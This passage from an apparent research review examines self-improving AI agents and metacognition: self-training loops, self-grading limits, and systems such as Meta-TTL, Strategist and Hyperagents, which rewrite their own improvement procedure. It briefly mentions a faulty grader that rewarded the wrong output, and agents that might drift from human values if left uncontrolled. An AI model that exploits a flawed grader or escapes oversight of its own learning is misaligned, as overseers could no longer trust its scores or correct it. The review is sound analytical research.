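| Scientific programming (ScienceAgentBench) | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 37.5% | 35.2% |
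| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The higher score on MLR-Bench comes entirely from delivering more papers, since a missing paper scores zero. AstaBench shows the same pattern. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so average quality may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it rose. Finishing more often is a real improvement, though a much simpler one than doing better research. The two coding benchmarks, which score work by running tests, show no improvement.

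Lee and colleagues also report that the trained model earned 1.2 to 1.6 times as many points per word of output on four research benchmarks. This figure combines higher scores with shorter output, so it is a weak measure of quality.

Much of what the model learned may have been how to use an ability it already had. Given only the task, the original model handed work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs, and the model trained twice did so in 87. After one cycle, the outside judges preferred the trained model's work 62.4% of the time across 11 tasks. When both models were told to organise a team, the figure fell to 53.5%. But teamwork can't explain the results on MLR-Bench, where none of the models handed work to another copy.

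There is better evidence that the model improved at inventing workflows. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out its own workflows and those the model wrote after one cycle. The outside judges preferred the results of the newer workflows 64% of the time.

### What limits each loop

A loop can only strengthen outputs that the model produces and the selector selects. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 40 of them, its most common answer is right. On another 40, it finds the right answer in one attempt out of ten, but gives a particular wrong answer in six. On the last 20, it never finds the right answer. If learning on one problem didn't affect the others, training with majority voting would teach the model to solve only the first 40, because voting would reward the wrong answer on the next 40. Training with a program that checks answers would teach it to solve 80.

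The limit for a self-grading loop depends on which answers the model's own check accepts most often. If the check accepts the right answer 60% of the time and the common wrong one 50%, each round of filtering multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by 1.2, and it becomes more common than the wrong one after about ten rounds. If the same false belief leads the model both to give the wrong answer and to accept it, the wrong answer becomes more common instead. The loop could finish anywhere between 0 and 80.

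In practice, learning on one problem does affect others, and this can raise the limit. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add without giving it hints, it was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. Each success made harder problems solvable. Zuo and colleagues also found that trained models could beat the original model's majority vote, because the votes became more accurate during training. On the knights and knaves puzzles, however, three rounds of self-grading made almost no additional puzzles solvable.

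An outside score can reward the wrong thing, as the faulty SpreadsheetBench grader did, and it is useless for problems that the model never solves. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improving systems. They find that some systems have improved their own process for making later changes, but only in limited settings, and that no study has established that improvement reliably accelerates.

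In open-ended work, a model's ability to judge strategies may limit improvement less than its ability to propose them. When Lee and colleagues replaced only Qwen's judge with GPT-5.5, the search for workflows improved less than when GPT-5.5 also wrote the new workflows. The original Qwen model still found a workflow that the outside judges unanimously preferred for 11 of 12 tasks, but it needed more attempts because it was weaker at proposing better strategies.

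## Must a self-improving agent direct its own learning?

When Qwen ranked its own workflows and learned from its best runs, people still chose the eight training tasks, the number of cycles and the training method. Liu and van der Schaar argue that a system can't keep improving for long this way. Their argument has three steps:

1. Self-improvement needs someone to judge what the learner can do, choose what it should learn next and how, and check whether the learning worked.
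2. If people fix these choices in advance, improvement eventually stalls, because the tasks change or because the agent outgrows the method.
3. An agent that is to keep improving at many kinds of task must therefore make these choices itself.

They call metacognition *extrinsic* when people, or a procedure people have fixed, make the choices, and *intrinsic* when the agent makes them. An agent's metacognition can still count as intrinsic if someone told it to reflect, because the distinction depends on who makes the decisions that shape the learning as it happens. For example, giving a bug-fixing agent a list of 500 bugs to practise on is extrinsic, while telling it to find out what it is bad at and practise that is intrinsic.

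Some systems have no component that does these jobs. STaR, for instance, does not estimate the model's ability or plan a course of study. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines self-improvement broadly enough to include STaR. Under its definition, the agent's activity produces a signal, such as a test result or a critique, and a system-level rule uses the signal to change the agent.

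### Is the problem that the procedure is external, or that it is fixed?

Liu and van der Schaar describe two ways that fixed procedures set by people can fail. A method may not suit every kind of work. For example, training on successful reasoning helps with maths but not with fine motor skills. A method can also stop working as the learner improves. For instance, an athlete new to a sport may progress quickly with simple corrections but needs subtler ones later.

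The procedures in these examples are both external and fixed, so the examples don't show which property causes the failure. An external procedure can adapt, just as an agent's own habits can be fixed. For example, a program could have the bug-fixing agent practise on the kinds of bug it currently fixes between 20% and 80% of the time. When the agent's success rate on one kind rises from 30% to 90%, the program drops that kind for harder ones. Liu and van der Schaar mention real methods like this, which choose training tasks by estimating how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. They class these methods as extrinsic because experts designed the tasks and the rule for choosing them.

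People can also revise a procedure whenever it stops working. Liu and van der Schaar object that this takes up people's time and slows progress. That is a good reason not to rely on people, but another model could revise the procedure instead.

An outside process can even choose how an agent learns, by trying each method and keeping the best, but the trials take time. Suppose there are eight ways to learn a new kind of work, and testing each one takes 10 hours. If the work changes every 200 hours, testing all eight leaves 120 hours to use the best one. If the work changes every 50 hours, it changes before the testing is finished. An agent that could correctly narrow the eight methods to two would need only 20 hours of testing, leaving 30 hours to use the better one. So an agent's insight into its own learning matters most when trials are slow and tasks change quickly.

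Liu and van der Schaar cite Song and colleagues' work on the generation-verification gap as evidence that agents outgrow fixed procedures. They take it to show that improvement loops lose their effect as a model's ability to solve problems outpaces its ability to check its answers. But the model checks its own answers in those loops, so the failure is in the model's own judgement. Outside judgement can restart progress, as the correct answers did in the third round of training on the knights and knaves puzzles.

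This evidence suggests that better judgement helps, whether it comes from the model or from elsewhere. Giving more decisions to a model that judges badly could make its learning worse. Liu and van der Schaar accept that models often misjudge their own abilities, and Liu and colleagues list poor calibration, overconfidence and weak self-monitoring as obstacles to learning.

### Voyager and Generative Agents

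Liu and van der Schaar support their position with three case studies in which the agent makes progressively more of the decisions: STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents.

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later study, describes Voyager's three parts. A curriculum agent picks the next task based on the surroundings and inventory. An action agent writes a program to carry it out, and a critic agent checks the result and gives feedback for another try if it failed. Voyager stores working programs in a skill library. It chooses what to learn but always learns in the same way, so Liu and van der Schaar count it as only partly intrinsic.

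*Voyager* (2023) reports that its agent did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by an expert. However, both of the alternative curricula it tested were easy to beat. The expert's was a fixed list of ten tasks, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond", although the experiment measured exploration. The other picked items at random from the 101 that Voyager had obtained, so the task could be to obtain an iron pickaxe before the agent had any wood.

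Neither alternative adapted to what the agent could already make. The comparison didn't include an external curriculum that did, such as a short program that always suggested an item one step beyond the current inventory. Voyager also didn't choose its tasks entirely on its own. According to *VoyagerVision*, the curriculum agent's prompt focused it on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond".

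Generative Agents are characters in a simulated world modelled on the game The Sims. They store memories of their experiences and occasionally reflect on them. For example, a character might notice a new interest in academic research and later plan its days around it. Liu and van der Schaar find that such agents develop in more varied ways, but note that the project wasn't mainly about learning to solve problems. It therefore provides little evidence on whether self-direction makes an agent better at a task.

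They call these observations "preliminary" and say that only systematic studies could establish the advantage of intrinsic metacognition. They prefer shared control to full agent control, since an agent left alone could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. People might set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or they might hand over decisions gradually as the agent proves trustworthy.

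### Learning how to give better advice

In 2025, Liu and van der Schaar could name few if any systems that revised how they learned. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, built one for agents that attempt the same task several times. An *actor*, Gemini 3 Flash, makes an attempt, and then a *meta-agent*, GPT-5, reads the record of every attempt so far and rewrites the actor's instructions. The system improves the meta-agent's own instructions for how to learn from past attempts.

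During training, a model studies a series of attempts and proposes a change to the meta-agent's instructions. The system keeps the change if it leads to better results on a set of validation tasks. The score gives more weight to later attempts:

score = sum of (attempt number × points earned) / sum of (attempt number × maximum points)

An actor that earns 0, 50 and then 100 points out of 100 scores 0.67, while one that earns them in the opposite order scores 0.33.

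The table shows scores on types of task not used in training. "Best rival" is the highest-scoring of the other learning methods, such as keeping a memory of past attempts or evolving the prompt.

| New tasks | No learning | Best rival | Meta-agent with ordinary instructions | Meta-agent with learned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventure games (Jericho) | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
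| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.694 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.272 | 0.525 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because only the meta-agent's instructions differ between them. The gain was large on the games and customer service but small on websites.

A large part of the learned instructions is about working out whether an attempt failed because the actor did not follow the advice or because the advice was wrong. The meta-agent also has to keep confirmed findings together with the conditions in which they held, and to try new ideas where a failure would lose few points.

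For example, in one unseen game, the actor had to balance a pair of scales. The meta-agent suggested adding a silver coin to one side, which failed, and then a spell, which also failed. Because the actor had followed the advice exactly, the meta-agent dropped the idea instead of rewording it. It then worked out from the record that the silver coin should replace a bronze one, which solved the puzzle. Each set of instructions began with the commands that had already earned points, so the two wrong guesses did not lower the score. Over six attempts, the actor scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25.

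In the main experiments GPT-5 was judging Gemini's attempts, so what looks like good metacognition here is knowledge of another model's strategies. Lou and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B in both roles, with the instructions learned in the main experiment. It scored 0.201 on the unseen games, against 0.094 without learning. They didn't test this setup with ordinary instructions, so the benefit of the learned instructions isn't clear.

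The system still needed outside scores. It used task scores to choose which instructions to keep during training, and the meta-agent saw results between attempts. On the websites, it learned whether its last answer had been right. The system froze the learned instructions before testing, and this fixed procedure still worked on unfamiliar games and websites.

Written diagnosis seemed to make training more efficient. When Lou and colleagues trained a small meta-agent, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on the reward alone, its score on the unseen games rose only from 0.168 to 0.174 after 1,920 trial runs. Revising its instructions based on a written diagnosis of its attempts raised the score to 0.232 in 350 runs. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights rather than its instructions, however, so diagnosis may not explain the whole difference.

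### Reflection with an answer key

*Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as metacognitive reflection. A model reads each question the agent got wrong, along with the correct answer, and assigns the mistake to one of six types, such as a calculation error or a misreading. The system groups similar failures, and for each group the model writes a short version of advice that warns of common mistakes and another version that suggests how to reason. For each category of question, the system then uses the version, or combination of the two, that gives the highest accuracy on separate validation questions.

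On the science questions in GPQA, GPT-3.5 scored 36.4% when it criticised and revised its own answers. Adding the warnings gave 38.2%, adding the reasoning advice gave 40.9%, and adding both gave 32.7%. Using validation accuracy to select the advice for each category gave 49.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from this external selection, because the model's advice sometimes lowered accuracy and the model did not decide where to use it.

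Hou and colleagues also compare their results with the 34.9% that an earlier paper reported for Gödel Agent, a system that rewrites its own code. GPT-3.5 already scored higher than this, at 36.4%, before receiving any advice, so its gain from 36.4% to 49.1% is the better measure of what reflection and selection added together.

The advice also didn't have to come from one particular model. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote it instead, GPT-3.5 scored 48.2%. This check was repeated on a second set of questions, but the published results are identical to those for GPQA, presumably by mistake, so only one comparison is usable. Even so, the method resembles a tutor marking a student's work with an answer key more than a student reflecting alone.

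### A growing library of strategies

*Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built something like Nelson and Narens's metacognitive library. GPT-6 designs strategies for three small Qwen3 models to carry out. A strategy might be to generate three answers, review each one and take a vote. The library stores each strategy's structure as a program that other strategies can reuse, along with its measured accuracy and cost and notes on when it works. For each set of questions, GPT-6 consults the library, tests five candidate strategies in each of ten rounds, and adds them to it.

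On 30 benchmarks, the chosen strategies averaged 74.7% accuracy. The comparison method averaged 74.0%, using for each benchmark whichever of 108 combinations of standard method and model setting had done best on its training questions. The main benefit was that the new strategies cost 39% less to run.

An outside score again picked the winning strategies, and their lead was partly luck. They beat the comparison method by 4.3 points on the questions used to choose them, but by only 0.7 points on fresh questions.

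Lu and colleagues tested the library's contribution by running the search without it on ten benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. This drop probably overstates the library's value, because the full system returns the comparison method when no new strategy beats it, and the version without a library had no such fallback. One benchmark, on which accuracy fell from 85% to 31%, also accounts for about 40% of the total difference. The median fall was 5.5 points.

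Stored strategies also helped on new tasks. On ten other benchmarks, GPT-6 retrieved five strategies, and a rule chose one based on their accuracy and cost on development questions. Average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the standard methods, though some of the largest gains came from much more expensive strategies. The strategy library holds conditional knowledge, but much of it came from measurements, and GPT-6 used it to direct other models.

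### An agent that edits its own improvement procedure

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing a fixed procedure with one that the agent can change. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that one program contains both a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which rewrites the program, including itself. They tested this on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows the median test score of five runs.

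| Improvement procedure | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, simple and general | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Fixed, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable by the agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable procedure clearly beat the simple one it started from, but its lead over the one people had adapted wasn't statistically significant. A fixed external procedure can therefore do well if it suits the task, although people have to adapt it.

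The zeros make the difference look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to use that format.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Agents from the procedure people had adapted made no progress, as Liu and van der Schaar would predict. Agents from the editable procedure reached 0.630 within 50 rounds. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so the useful part was the method of improvement. The meta agents had built a tool to track scores across versions and a memory to store explanations of what had worked.

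The researchers froze these meta agents during the transfer test. This result and Meta-TTL's suggest that a fixed procedure can still work when the task changes if it is general enough, since the procedures that failed were narrow. Neither test ran long enough to show whether an agent would eventually outgrow a general procedure too.

The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the procedure keep changing for 200 rounds on the maths task, the transferred agents scored 0.640 and agents starting from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred agents' experience in improving may mostly have given them a head start. Throughout the main experiments, outside tests scored each version, and a rule that the agents couldn't edit chose which versions to build on.

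### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows how much an agent gains from judging its own strategies well, because each changes several things at once. Better instructions for Meta-TTL's meta-agent affect both its diagnosis and its proposals. Strategist's library gives the proposer new material as well as information about what works, and a hyperagent can rewrite almost everything. A decisive experiment would hold the proposer, the budget and the outside score fixed, and vary only how well the agent judges its own strategies.

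It could work like this. In each round, the same model proposes eight changes to the bug-fixing agent's skills. The agent ranks them, but the budget allows only the top two to be tested. Outside tests then decide whether to keep either one. The researchers run this loop with different rankings in place of the agent's own:

- a random ranking
- the agent's ranking
- a ranking by another model that has read the same records
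- the true ranking, which the researchers get by testing all eight changes many times and keeping the results secret

The agent writes its ranking in every version, even when the loop doesn't use it, so that all versions use the same resources. The proposer sees only the test results, not the agent's comments, which could improve its proposals. The researchers' extra tests don't count towards the budget because they are only for the comparison.

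Mixing the true ranking with a random one produces a judge of any desired quality. If the loop uses the true ranking in 60% of rounds and a random one in the rest, the judge's pairwise accuracy is 80% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%). Suppose exactly one of the eight changes helps. A random ranking puts it in the top two 25% of the time, and the 80% judge does so 70% of the time (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 25%). If the tests are reliable, the loop finds a helpful change every four rounds on average with random rankings and about every 1.4 rounds with the 80% judge.

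The result would be a curve showing how improvement on new tasks varies with quality of judgement. If the agent reached the same final performance with random rankings, but more slowly, self-judgement would be useful but not necessary. If random rankings led to a lower plateau however long the loop ran, better judgement would be necessary to improve past it. If another model's rankings worked as well as the agent's own, the agent would need good judgement, but it could come from another model and would not require self-knowledge.

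Such an experiment would need many runs. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of four points, detecting a three-point difference between two versions takes about 28 runs of each.

Two extensions would test Liu and van der Schaar's argument more directly. In the first, the ranking alone would decide which change to keep, and outside tests would only measure the agent at the end. The second would switch the work halfway from fixing bugs to building spreadsheets, and compare a fixed training plan, an outside program that adapts the plan to recent results, and an agent that plans for itself. If the adaptive program kept up with the agent, that would mean fixed plans fail because they are fixed, not because they are external.

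Liu and van der Schaar propose three ways to evaluate an agent's control over its learning, and the experiment would use all of them. *Outcome* evaluation measures how fast the agent improves overall, which they admit is only indirect evidence of metacognition. *Task* evaluation measures how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task, so the experiment would also give each finished agent a new kind of work and a limited number of attempts. *Component* evaluation tests one function at a time, such as the agent's ability to tell which change will help.

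Component evaluation is difficult because it requires knowing whether the agent passed over a better option, and most systems never test the options they reject. The secret tests of all eight changes would provide this information, but the researchers would have to repeat them as the agent improved, because a change that helps a weak agent may not help a strong one.
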